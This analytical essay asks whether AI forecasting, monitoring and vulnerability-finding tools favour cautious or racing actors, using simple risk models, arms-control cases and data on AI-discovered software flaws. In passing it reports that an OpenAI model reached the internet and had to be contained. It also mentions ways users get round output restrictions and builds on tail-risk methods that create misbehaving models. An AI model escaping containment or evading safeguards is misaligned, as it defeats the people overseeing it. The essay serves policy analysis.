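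| Access to the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

People in a hurry scored 0.74 higher on average with a chatbot throughout than with none, while people with time scored 1.05 lower. An ordinary chatbot that is always available therefore seems to reward speed. There is strong evidence that the chatbot's effect depends on the time available, but neither difference is statistically significant on its own. The experiment used GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, and a better one might help patient users more.

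Having the chatbot from the start seems to have made people settle their views too early. They found hardly any more arguments of their own in the extra 20 minutes, while those who began alone found about two more. With 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot only at the end scored as well as those who never had it, and their arguments were less one-sided. But with 10 minutes, people with late access scored lowest of all. Withholding the AI until the user has thought about the problem therefore favours patience, partly by making the tool worse for anyone in a hurry.

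### Building patience into a tool

The delay model helps compare ways to slow a tool down. One is enforced review, in which users can't act on the tool's answer until they have spent a minimum time examining it. With *k* at 1, a three-day minimum doesn't affect the cautious actor, which would have taken 3.9 days anyway. The racing actor is right 95% of the time instead of 80%, but its net score drops from 48 points to 35, which is still better than deciding without the tool.

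If the minimum review period is too long, the racing actor will stop using the tool. In the original model, this happens at almost five days. If the actor's snap judgement is right half the time, it happens at about 2.2 days, so a three-day review would drive the actor away. Review periods therefore have to be shorter than designers might like, and users have to spend them thinking. A laboratory could have its staff write down their own estimates before seeing the AI's answer, and then require a named person to explain any change.

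Reviewers must also be willing to disagree with the machine. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's advice too readily. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that the military group was less prone to it, which suggests that training helps. The paper also warns that standing orders to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants could do harm even if the staff have no automation bias.

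Another option is to make the AI itself reflect before it recommends anything. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera's war game with a small open-weight model and asked it to write private thoughts before acting. The average escalation score fell by 28% when the model was told to balance objectives against the risk of provoking others, and by 57% when it was told to think about de-escalation. Only the second result was statistically significant. The subject of the reflection seems to have mattered more than the pause. They ran each version only ten times and didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so the calmer advice may have been worse. A racing user could also delete the instruction to reflect.

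Scheduled updates are another way to slow users down. Statistical offices publish unemployment figures at a fixed hour, so nobody gains by checking every minute. A forecaster that published its answers once a week would make users wait 3.5 days on average. In the delay model, the cautious actor's gain from the tool would fall from 42 points to about 35. The racing actor would wait only if the next update was less than 2.4 days away, and its average gain would fall from 48 points to about 8.

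The weekly schedule gives a much better uplift gap than enforced review, but it may be more dangerous. Under the schedule, the racing actor goes ahead without the tool about two-thirds of the time and decides with no deliberation, whereas enforced review keeps it thinking. Scheduled updates make more sense for information that would provoke a hasty response, such as a ranking of laboratories, than for warnings that could prevent a mistake.

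Designers can also choose which questions a tool answers best. A forecast of which training method will work this week is most useful to a company in a hurry. A ten-year estimate of how a type of AI system will affect employment or security is of little use to a company that expects the race to end next year, but very useful to a legislature writing a law that will last for decades. However, long-horizon forecasts are hard to check, and they would also help some racing actors, such as a state planning a twenty-year arms programme.

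Cautious actors also sometimes need speed. A company trying to contain a model that has reached the internet, as OpenAI had to in September 2026, needs advice within hours, and so does a health agency facing a new pathogen. A tool with enforced delays should let users skip them in an emergency. To stop racing users from claiming that a product launch is an emergency, the tool could give fast answers only for containing harm that has already begun, and report each use of this exception to an outside reviewer.

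## Whether the tool reveals risks or opportunities

A quick answer can still slow its user down if it shows that a project is dangerous. Many people therefore expect information about hazards to favour caution, unlike information about who is ahead, and it often does. But an accurate forecast can also lead a project's owner to proceed by showing that the project is safer than they feared.

A simple model shows which actors change course. Suppose a project brings its owner a gain of *B* if it succeeds and a loss of *L* if it ends in disaster, while holding back brings neither. If the chance of disaster is *p*, going ahead is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average, which is positive when *p* is below a threshold of *B*/(*B* + *L*). The threshold is 10% for a cautious actor with *L* = 9*B* and 40% for a racing actor with *L* = 1.5*B*.

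Each actor's project has a 15% chance of disaster on the available evidence. Only the racing actor goes ahead. Both actors then get an accurate forecasting tool, which returns 5% with probability 7/9 and 50% with probability 2/9. Both go ahead if they see 5% and stop if they see 50%.

| | Cautious actor | Racing actor |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster risk without the tool | 0% | 15% |
| Disaster risk with the tool | 3.9% | 3.9% |
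| Average payoff without the tool | 0 | 0.625*B* |
| Average payoff with the tool | 0.389*B* | 0.681*B* |
| Uplift | 0.389*B* | 0.056*B* |

The cautious actor gets seven times as much uplift as the racing actor, but all of the reduction in risk comes from the racing actor. The cautious actor becomes more dangerous because it now sometimes goes ahead.

This happens because accurate forecasts have to average to the estimate the evidence already supported, here 15%. If some forecasts are worse than 15%, others must be better. An actor that was going ahead would change its plans only after bad news, and one that was holding back would do so only after good news.

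The effect on total risk therefore depends on how many actors of each kind there are. With one of each, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 15% to about 7.6%, if both get the same forecast and accidents are otherwise independent. With one racing actor and four cautious ones, it rises to 17.6%. The extra risk can be justified if the cautious actors counted everyone's losses in *L*, because they then accepted it for a benefit that outweighs it. But if they counted only their own losses, nobody considered the added danger to bystanders.

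Hazard information makes even a cautious actor safer if that actor would otherwise have gone ahead. It might go ahead because it wrongly believes the risk is 5% when the evidence supports 15%, which is the kind of unforced error that worries Finnveden. It might also go ahead because it fears a rival. If holding back would let a rival win and make the cautious actor lose *B*, its threshold rises to 20%. It then goes ahead at a 15% risk, and the tool cuts that risk to 3.9%, as it does for the racing actor.

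### Tools that look for trouble

Even a tool that looks only for hazards can reassure users, because if it detects them reliably, a search that finds none is some evidence of safety. The hazards it does find can also help someone who wants to exploit them.

Failure searches look for rare ways a system can go wrong. If an AI model gives a harmful answer once in a million replies, a test of a thousand replies will almost certainly miss it, but a service that sends 50 million replies a day will produce about 50 harmful answers daily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate such rates without collecting millions of answers. The tester makes an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity, then uses that version to work out how often the normal one would misbehave. The method is meant to guide decisions about release,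 so a low estimate also gives developers a reason to launch. The method also requires the tester to make a model that misbehaves readily.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a search that estimates how often prompts will provoke a severe failure and maps the kinds of prompt that do so, without access to the model's internals. The search made all 12 models tested consume excessive resources, though the estimated probabilities varied greatly with the model and the mix of prompts. The map can help a developer repair the model or an attacker choose a target. The probability alone is less useful to an attacker, but a developer can't tell from it what to fix.

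Incident databases collect reports of past failures. NASA has run one for American aviation since 1976, where pilots can report near misses confidentially, and the AI Incident Database does something similar for harm involving AI. These records help people avoid repeating mistakes, but they can't contain a disaster that has never happened. They also show what a technology can do. When OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet, other companies learned about both a danger and a rival model's abilities.

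Early-warning indicators are meant to detect problems before they happen. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) reports that training a language model to predict disruptions from news cut its calibration error from 0.174 to 0.053. Calibration error is the typical gap between forecast probabilities and how often events occurred. A hospital warned of a disruption could look for another supplier, but a trader with the same warning could buy up the stock first.

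Risk and opportunity are even more closely linked in financial warnings, because anyone who trusts a warning can trade on it immediately. *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks* (2026) tested an AI-based signal of extreme price moves in shares popular with online investors. The signal preceded 52% of the extreme moves in Nokia's shares, its best result, but only 24% in another stock, and it gave many false warnings.

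Designers can focus their tools on hazards that offer little profit to whoever hears about them first. For example, a warning that a laboratory's containment system is weak mostly helps the laboratory fix it, but the first people to hear of a coming shortage can profit by hoarding.

### Accuracy on rare, severe events

The threshold model assumes an accurate tool, but accuracy is hard to demonstrate for rare disasters. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 1% will have an average Brier score of 0.0099, and one who says 0% will score 0.0100 (lower is better). The better forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 1,600 independent questions, which is more than anyone can ask about catastrophes and wait to have answered.

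The successes of superforecasters don't show how well forecasting can assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, respond to a complaint by Nassim Taleb and colleagues that forecasting tournaments are no way to assess such risks. The tournaments asked about events that experts had judged 10% to 90% likely and whose outcomes would soon be known. The superforecasting programme's Brier scores, which measure forecasting error, were 25% to 70% lower than its competitors'. Tetlock and colleagues accept that there are sound statistical reasons to expect this advantage to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. Neither they nor their critics know how quickly it shrinks.

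The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, which gives some direct evidence. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on the risks, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a rule that always predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so its record would have been just as good right before a catastrophe.

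Some events that forecasters thought unlikely did happen, such as AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to that happening so early. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But participants' short-run accuracy had no clear relationship with their views on existential risk, so readers can't use a good record on ordinary questions to decide whose estimate of a catastrophe to believe.

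AI forecasters have their own weaknesses. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that older models were fairly well calibrated when they gave an event less than a 10% chance, but overconfident when they thought it likely. The result for unlikely events is encouraging, but that range includes both 5% and 0.05% risks, which call for very different precautions. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding news articles improved AI forecasts on some subjects but worsened them on others, where the models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events. A hazard monitor that continuously processes news could have the same problem.

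More surprisingly, *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models can make worse forecasts. The study tested up to 29 models on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly turn, such as infections in an epidemic. Each model gave a range of possible values instead of a yes-or-no answer. On records of measles in American states from 1928 to 1962, the more capable models did better two weeks ahead but worse 20 weeks ahead. They detected the growth but extended it too far, so their highest estimates were much too high. In a test on Brazilian inflation in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end the rise but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

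The same error exaggerates a hazard when infections are rising and an opportunity when house prices are rising. Ordinary scoring can hide this error. When Merrill and colleagues turned some of the same forecasts into yes-or-no predictions, the more capable models looked better again. ForecastBench also uses yes-or-no questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably caught up with superforecasters on that benchmark.

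The error didn't appear with influenza or with quantities that grew steadily, and telling the models that the measles figures described a communicable disease removed most of it at 20 weeks. Merrill and colleagues chose their data on COVID-19, house prices and inflation because the growth trend had broken, so these data can't show how often the error would occur in practice. They didn't choose the measles data this way, so those results are better evidence that the error isn't caused by how they selected data.

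### How good an alarm must be

Limited accuracy affects the two actors differently. Tetlock and colleagues give rough figures for how missed dangers trade off against false alarms at the level of skill a superforecaster has on ordinary questions. Suppose an alarm with the same skill has to distinguish the threshold model's 50% case from its 5% case.

| Setting of the alarm | Dangerous cases caught | Safe cases flagged | Risk after an alarm | Risk after silence |
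|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 16% | 26% | 12% |
| Middle | 84% | 50% | 20% | 9% |
| Sensitive | 99% | 90% | 16% | 6% |

The racing actor stops only if the risk of disaster reaches 40%, so it ignores the alarm at every setting. The cautious actor also ignores the alarm at the strict setting, but at the other two settings it goes ahead when the alarm doesn't go off. At the middle setting this happens 42% of the time, and the cautious actor's disaster risk rises from zero to 3.7%. A mediocre alarm can therefore lead the cautious actor to take more risk without changing what the racing actor does.

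To stop the racing actor, the alarm must be more than 12 times as likely to sound in a dangerous case as in a safe one. At this level of forecasting skill, it reaches that ratio only when set so strictly that it misses about 95% of dangerous cases. Making the alarm more sensitive weakens each warning, so a builder who wants to influence racing actors has to improve the forecasts.

### When safety improvements encourage risk

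If users repair a fault that a tool has found, the project becomes safer, but more actors may then be willing to go ahead with it. This is called risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car-safety rules had saved no lives overall because drivers responded by taking more risks. Later research has mostly found a smaller effect.

In the threshold model, suppose repairs reduce each project's risk from 15% to 9%. The racing actor's project becomes safer, but the cautious actor now goes ahead too. If disasters are independent, the chance of at least one rises from 15% to 17.2%. If the repairs had reduced each project's risk to 4%, that chance would have fallen to 7.8%.

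Stafford and colleagues find a similar pattern in their model of two states racing to deploy a technology. A state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. In an example where enmity is low and one state is ahead, neither uses its most powerful version before mastering it if each use carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Below about 17%, both use it at every stage. In the model, with the values that Stafford and colleagues chose, safety research that reduces the risk of each use from 22% to 15% raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to 16%.

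This is less likely when enmity is greater. Bitter rivals may already be using the most dangerous version of the technology, so any safety improvement helps. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes delay sharing safety findings until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a weaker version safe enough to replace the powerful one. But delay leaves anyone already using the dangerous version without the fix.

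When a tool finds faults, diagnosis and repair can therefore have opposite effects. Finding a fault that nobody knows how to fix raises the user's estimate of the danger and may lead them to stop the project. Partly repairing the fault lowers that estimate and may lead them to resume.

### Warnings that advertise a technology

A warning can also attract people to the thing it warns against. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) distinguishes two ways this happens. An idea hazard arises when a general idea helps someone do harm, even without the details. For example, showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes others more likely to succeed in building one. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which already public facts matter. An attacker has to search many possible ways to do harm for the best one. The better defenders are at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more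 of that search they do for the attacker.

Both friends and enemies have responded in this way. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and it helped start the American bomb programme. In a 1999 memo later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on social media that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, had done more than anyone else to speed up its development. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This is one person's view, but Altman was well placed to know about that decision.

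In the threshold model, such warnings raise *B* as well as *p*. Suppose the racing actor concludes from a report that the risk is 50%, but also that success would be worth twice as much as it had thought. Its threshold rises from 40% to 57%, so it goes ahead. The same doubling raises the cautious actor's threshold from 10% to 18%, so it would now accept the original 15% risk.

Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who discovers that someone is hiding it may conclude that it is valuable. He hopes that studying risks reduces them on balance, but gives no estimate. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for forecasting tournaments on threats to humanity, includes a section on managing information hazards.

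A tool can reduce the problem by describing how a project might fail without describing how much power it would bring. Some hazards are easier to discuss this way. The nuclear winter studies of the 1980s, for instance, warned that smoke from burning cities could cool the planet, an effect that offered an attacker no advantage. It is harder to warn about an AI system that could take over a country's networks without implying that someone might want to own it.

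### Tilting a tool towards alarm

A builder who exaggerates danger can lose influence over the racing actor, which most needs stopping. A cautious builder may be tempted to do this because honest forecasts sometimes encourage people. Suppose the builder makes the accurate tool report 50% in some cases where the risk is really 5%. If the racing actor knows about this and it happens in more than about 8% of the safe cases, a report of 50% implies a real risk of less than 40%, which is too low to stop the racing actor. It then ignores every warning, and its disaster risk returns to 15%, while the cautious actor still obeys the warnings.

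Users who don't know that the tool exaggerates may heed its warnings for a while. If it also answers ordinary questions, they can discover the bias quickly by checking its record. If it only forecasts disasters, they may not find out for decades, but they will see a long series of warnings about disasters that didn't happen.

After a disaster, people may make the opposite mistake. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes the "forecaster's dilemma", in which forecasts attract attention only when something extreme happens, as after the 2008 financial crisis. Someone who always predicts calamity then looks more accurate than a skilled forecaster. Giving extra weight to extreme outcomes when scoring forecasts doesn't solve this, because it gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. Builders should publish the tool's whole record, including years without extreme events.

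Too much alarm also makes it harder to choose between precautions. Tetlock and colleagues warn that if nobody sorts plausible dangers from implausible ones, any group with a frightening enough story can veto a technology. They want forecasters to estimate the probabilities and policymakers to decide how much risk justifies an alarm.

That division of labour allows a tool to favour caution without misleading anyone. Its designer can choose questions that draw attention to risks and still have the tool answer them honestly. A planning tool might list the ten most likely ways for a project to cause serious harm, with an honest probability for each, before it offers any advice on getting started. A regulator could then require an outside review of any project with more than, say, a 5% chance of disaster. The racing actor would see the same probabilities as everyone else, but it could no longer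 use its own 40% threshold to decide whether the project went ahead.

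## Whether the output is easier to use for defence or for advantage

An honest list of the ways a project could fail is also useful to anyone who wants it to fail. If a tool discovers that a hospital's main and backup generators share one fuel pipe, the hospital can lay a second pipe, but an extortionist who learns this can also threaten to cut the existing one.

Whether the hospital or the extortionist gains more from the finding depends partly on who can act on it. Only the hospital can lay a second pipe, but anyone with a saw can cut the existing one. Speed also matters, because laying the second pipe may take a month, while cutting the first takes a few minutes. A third factor is whether the finding remains useful after someone acts on it. Once the second pipe is in place, the extortionist can do little with the finding, however many copies exist. Advice on how to frighten hospital managers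 into paying would be more dangerous, because the same threats could work on the next hospital.

### Telling defence from attack

States face a similar problem with weapons. A state that buys tanks to protect itself can also use them to invade, so its neighbours buy tanks too and everyone may end up less safe. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of this "security dilemma" depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The most dangerous case is when attack has the advantage and the preparations look alike, because even peaceful states then arm like aggressors and gain by striking first. If the preparations look different, a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying only defensive weapons, and it gets a warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive ones.

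One of Jervis's tests for telling offensive weapons from defensive ones was mobility. A fort can keep an army out but can't occupy the enemy's land, while mobile heavy artillery is most useful for breaking through forts. Another test was whether a weapon depends on surprise, since weapons that do are almost always offensive. Many weapons are hard to classify. For example, Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look defensive.

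Both tests also work for epistemic tools. A scanner that runs only inside its owner's systems is mainly defensive, like a fort, while one that can examine any company's product from outside can also be used for attack, like mobile artillery. If a finding would lose its value once its subject heard about it, people probably want it mainly for attack.

A purely defensive tool can still help a racing actor. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that central European countries would change their policies once German forts made a French invasion impossible. A laboratory that has secured its models against theft may similarly feel free to race harder, or it may feel able to slow down, since in the race models a safer lead allows more precautions.

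Moving the balance part of the way towards defence may not help either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large forces to deter each other and any war is large. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. The result applies to rivals that can attack each other, so it doesn't cover a hospital and an extortionist, where the hospital can't attack back.

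### A model with 100 flaws

Better tools often reach both sides. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. One of its models concerns zero days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently, and the defender immediately fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which number 100*p*(1 − *p*) on average. That is 16 when *p* is 0.2, 25 when *p* is 0.5 and 9 when *p* is 0.9.

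Better tools therefore help the attacker at first. When both sides find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so most of the attacker's discoveries stay useful. Once *p* passes 0.5, the defender's growing coverage outweighs the attacker's extra discoveries. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where armies leave gaps in a front line until they are large enough to fill it.

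The model assumes that the defender instantly repairs every flaw it finds. If the defender repairs only a share *r* of those flaws before the attacker can use them, the attacker has 100*p*(1 − *rp*) usable flaws left.

| Chance of finding each flaw | All found flaws repaired in time | Half repaired in time | One-tenth repaired in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 18 | 19.6 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
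| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 | 81.9 |

The attacker's total now peaks when *p* is 1/(2*r*). If the defender repairs half or less of what it finds, *p* never passes that peak, so every improvement in a tool that both sides have helps the attacker.

Giving the tool only to the defender works much better. If the defender's *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.9 while the attacker's stays at 0.2, the number of flaws the attacker can use falls from 16 to 2 if the defender repairs every flaw it finds, and from 18 to 11 if it repairs half of them in time.

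The defender also does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe think might happen with highly optimised tools. If the correlation between their discoveries is *c*, the number of flaws left with complete repair is 100*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). At a *p* of 0.5, a correlation of 0.4 reduces this number from 25 to 15. Defenders therefore have reason to scan their software with the tools attackers are most likely to have.

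The model covers a single round in which nobody adds new flaws. Real developers add them with each release, so a defender has to find and fix flaws faster than developers add them. An attacker may also need only one flaw, and even when *p* is 0.99 and every flaw found is fixed, there is a 63% chance that at least one usable flaw remains.

In some contests, the defender never gains the advantage, even as both sides grow. If ten missiles face ten interceptors that each hit half the time, five missiles get through on average, and with a hundred of each, fifty do. A defender has to stop each missile separately, whereas a flaw only has to be repaired once. Fraudulent messages seem more like missiles than flaws, so a tool that improved both the writing and the filtering of such messages might mostly help the fraudsters.

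### Repair falls behind discovery

By 2026, AI had made software flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first month or so of a scheme giving selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

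Repairs were slower in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Across all levels of severity, they had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Many of these reports were only weeks old, and Anthropic expected more patches soon.

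The public record had improved little by November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives figures compiled by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. Anthropic's public ledger contained 5,276 distinct flaws that reviewers had confirmed, and listed 217 of them, about 4%, as fixed.

The November figure is probably an undercount. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 202 fixes in the ledger, while Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421. But even if the true November figure were several times higher, it would be far below the one-half needed in the model. Attackers don't know about all the remaining flaws, since they would have to find them too, and Garrity says that almost none of the flaws with public identifiers are being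 exploited.

Checking reports takes much of the time. OpenSSL's maintainers, who look after a widely used encryption library, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and as many as 70 a month in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Over 12 months, only about one report in ten led to a published flaw. AI also overstates how serious flaws are. Garrity compared the ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave the same Glasswing findings, and found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source reward programme in October 2026 after a rise in invalid ones.

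Even when a patch exists, users have to install it. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) describes a report by IBM and Red Hat, which cites a study in which companies took 358 days to repair half of the flaws in their third-party components. If they repaired a constant share of the remaining flaws each day, they would have repaired only 16% after 90 days. An attacker may need far less time. An IBM executive quoted by TechRadar put the shortest time to exploit a flaw at 29 minutes.

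Hurrying to patch software flaws also does damage. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that companies and researchers had disclosed more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025. It adds that recent outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration suggest that rushed patches are breaking systems.

Flaws are fixed faster when the people who find them can also fix them. In three weeks, companies used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies working on their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually go through volunteers. The figure comes from Anthropic, which sells the tool, but the explanation fits the slow progress elsewhere.

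A defensive tool should deliver tested repairs along with the flaws, and no faster than people can check them. A maintainer who can repair 20 flaws a month gains little from a list of 200 beyond the ability to choose the worst ones first, and a thief who steals the list would still have 180 unrepaired flaws to exploit after a month. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they don't have enough time to design patches.

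### Monitoring that can also select targets

Information about places and people is harder to make safe than information about software flaws, because its subjects can't change as easily as a programmer can patch a flaw. A satellite image of a data centre could confirm that a laboratory has kept a promise not to expand, but it could also show a saboteur where the power lines enter. Cold War satellites could likewise both count missiles and locate them.

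Automated open-source intelligence can also be used for defence or for advantage. Forethought sketches a system that would store facts and earlier inferences about organisations and people, and apply them to each news story. A profile of a minister's debts and ambitions could help a journalist explain a suspicious vote, but a lobbyist could also use it to decide what to offer the minister. Forethought thinks such tools are most likely to do good if many people have them. Wide access would protect the public from manipulation better than it would protect the minister.

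The risk that monitoring will expose targets can also prevent agreements. Two rival states could both save money by limiting their weapons, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears secret cheating, though a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse such inspections because the inspectors would learn too much else, such as how to attack a base they were checking for banned missiles.

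An agreement must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather attack than keep the agreement. Suppose that deterring cheating requires a 70% chance of detecting it, and that a state can safely expose no more than 30% of its other military sites. If each 10 percentage points of detection exposes 3% of those sites, reaching 70% exposes 21%, and a deal is possible. At 6% per 10 points, it exposes 42%, so no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

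In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring revealed nothing militarily useful, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This result depends on inspections detecting cheating almost perfectly, which is more plausible for shipyards than for software.

Coe and Vaynman's historical cases suggest that the success of an arms agreement depends heavily on what it limits. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces for fear of exposing weaknesses, while France wanted inspections to make sure that Germany stayed weaker. The most successful agreement covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors although it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq feared the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein, but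 he may also have obstructed them to make Iran believe that he still had the weapons.

The trade-off is worst when the restricted activity takes place near other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which requires visits to a few large plants, with a ban on making weapons from it, which could require searches of many military bases. For AI, a limit on a data centre's electricity use should be easier to monitor safely than a ban on a training method, because inspectors can read a meter without seeing any code. A sensor that detects only the banned activity makes agreements easier, but a tool that combines every available image and document may give states more reason to hide.

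### Restricting what the tool reveals

Designers can restrict a tool's output, for example by giving less detail, so that it loses more of its value for attack than for defence. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which let its members fly over each other's territory, limited ordinary cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. An AI monitor could similarly report how many data centres in a country exceed an agreed limit without giving their locations.

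Totals can still reveal individual cases. If a monitor publishes the total electricity use of 20 sites one week and of only 19 of them the next, and use at those 19 hasn't changed, anyone can work out the missing site's use by subtraction. In 2018, journalists and analysts noticed that a fitness company's map of its users' combined exercise routes showed the outlines of military bases in deserts where few other people jogged.

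Withholding details prevents honest users from checking the result. Anthropic mostly published totals and a few examples, because details of unrepaired flaws would have put users at risk. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that the company was asking people to trust it without releasing details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). The owner of a flawed system also needs the full finding, because a total doesn't help them repair it. An independent auditor who could see everything would help outsiders trust the totals, but they would have to trust the auditor.

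Delaying publication favours defence when a finding loses its value for attack sooner than its value for defence. A month-old image of a warship is little use for sinking it but can still confirm how many warships a navy has. The finder of a software flaw traditionally waits up to 90 days before publishing, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

While disclosure of a flaw is delayed, honest users run risks they don't know about. A hospital might have disconnected a flawed machine if it had heard about the flaw in the first week. The protection that delay offers may also be weakening. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build working attacks from public clues about a flaw before its details come out. Delay is also a poor choice for news that a rival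 has stopped racing, since in Fudenberg and Koh's models slow news of a stop can keep both sides racing.

A third option is equal disclosure, in which the subject of a finding, or every rival, receives it at the same time as the user does. This removes surprise, so a saboteur gains little from a report on a fence's weak point if the guards receive it too. A treaty-monitoring tool remains almost as useful as before. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, any member could obtain copies of the photographs from any flight.

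Honest users often need confidentiality. If a tool disclosed its use equally to everyone, a journalist investigating a fraud would warn the suspect, and a ministry's questions would show other governments what it was worried about. A laboratory that had to share every test of its defences with competitors might stop testing. Equal disclosure therefore suits shared monitoring much better than private advice, though even in shared monitoring it could reveal that a race is dangerously close.

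The last option is to restrict what a tool will answer about named people or sites. It might explain a minister's votes and declared interests but refuse to work out where the minister's children go to school. It might describe power station security in general but not the weaknesses of a particular station.

Such limits also block legitimate work. From 1997, American law limited the resolution of images of Israel that American satellite companies could sell, and archaeologists complained that they couldn't properly monitor damage to ancient sites. The government relaxed the limit in 2020. An AI tool's restrictions could similarly obstruct a regulator examining a particular data centre, or a dissident who wants to know how easily someone could find her.

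Exceptions can reduce this drawback. Anthropic lets security professionals apply to use its models without some of the safeguards against misuse, though any such check burdens small groups more than large companies. Users can also evade the limits by describing a person without naming them, or by splitting a question into several that look harmless. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers may be able to remove the limits. Small, cautious groups find these models attractive because they don't have to rely on a supplier, but restrictions on output are hard to enforce for the same reason.

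## Whether truth-seeking tools favour those who are right

Restricting a tool's output can make it less useful for attack, but some people hope that tools for reasoning and debate hardly need such restrictions, because they work best for whoever is right. Scott Alexander popularised this idea in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). He calls a weapon symmetric if it works equally well for any side. A punch hurts as much whoever throws it, and a tobacco company can hire film-makers as good as a health agency's. An asymmetric weapon is stronger in the hands of the good side. His main example is logical debate, because logic, done properly, can only prove things that are true.

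Alexander argues that when both sides rely on symmetric weapons, the side with the better speaker or the bigger army wins. He doesn't tell people to give these weapons up, since their opponents won't. But he thinks winning this way is luck, and the wins and losses will roughly cancel out over the years. Debate is slow and changes few minds at a time, but he argues that it consistently favours the side that is right.

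He makes this claim only for ideal conditions, in which everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and he accepts that such conditions may never occur. He uses "debate" to mean a conversation between two willing people who respect each other, stick to one subject and have no audience cheering them on.

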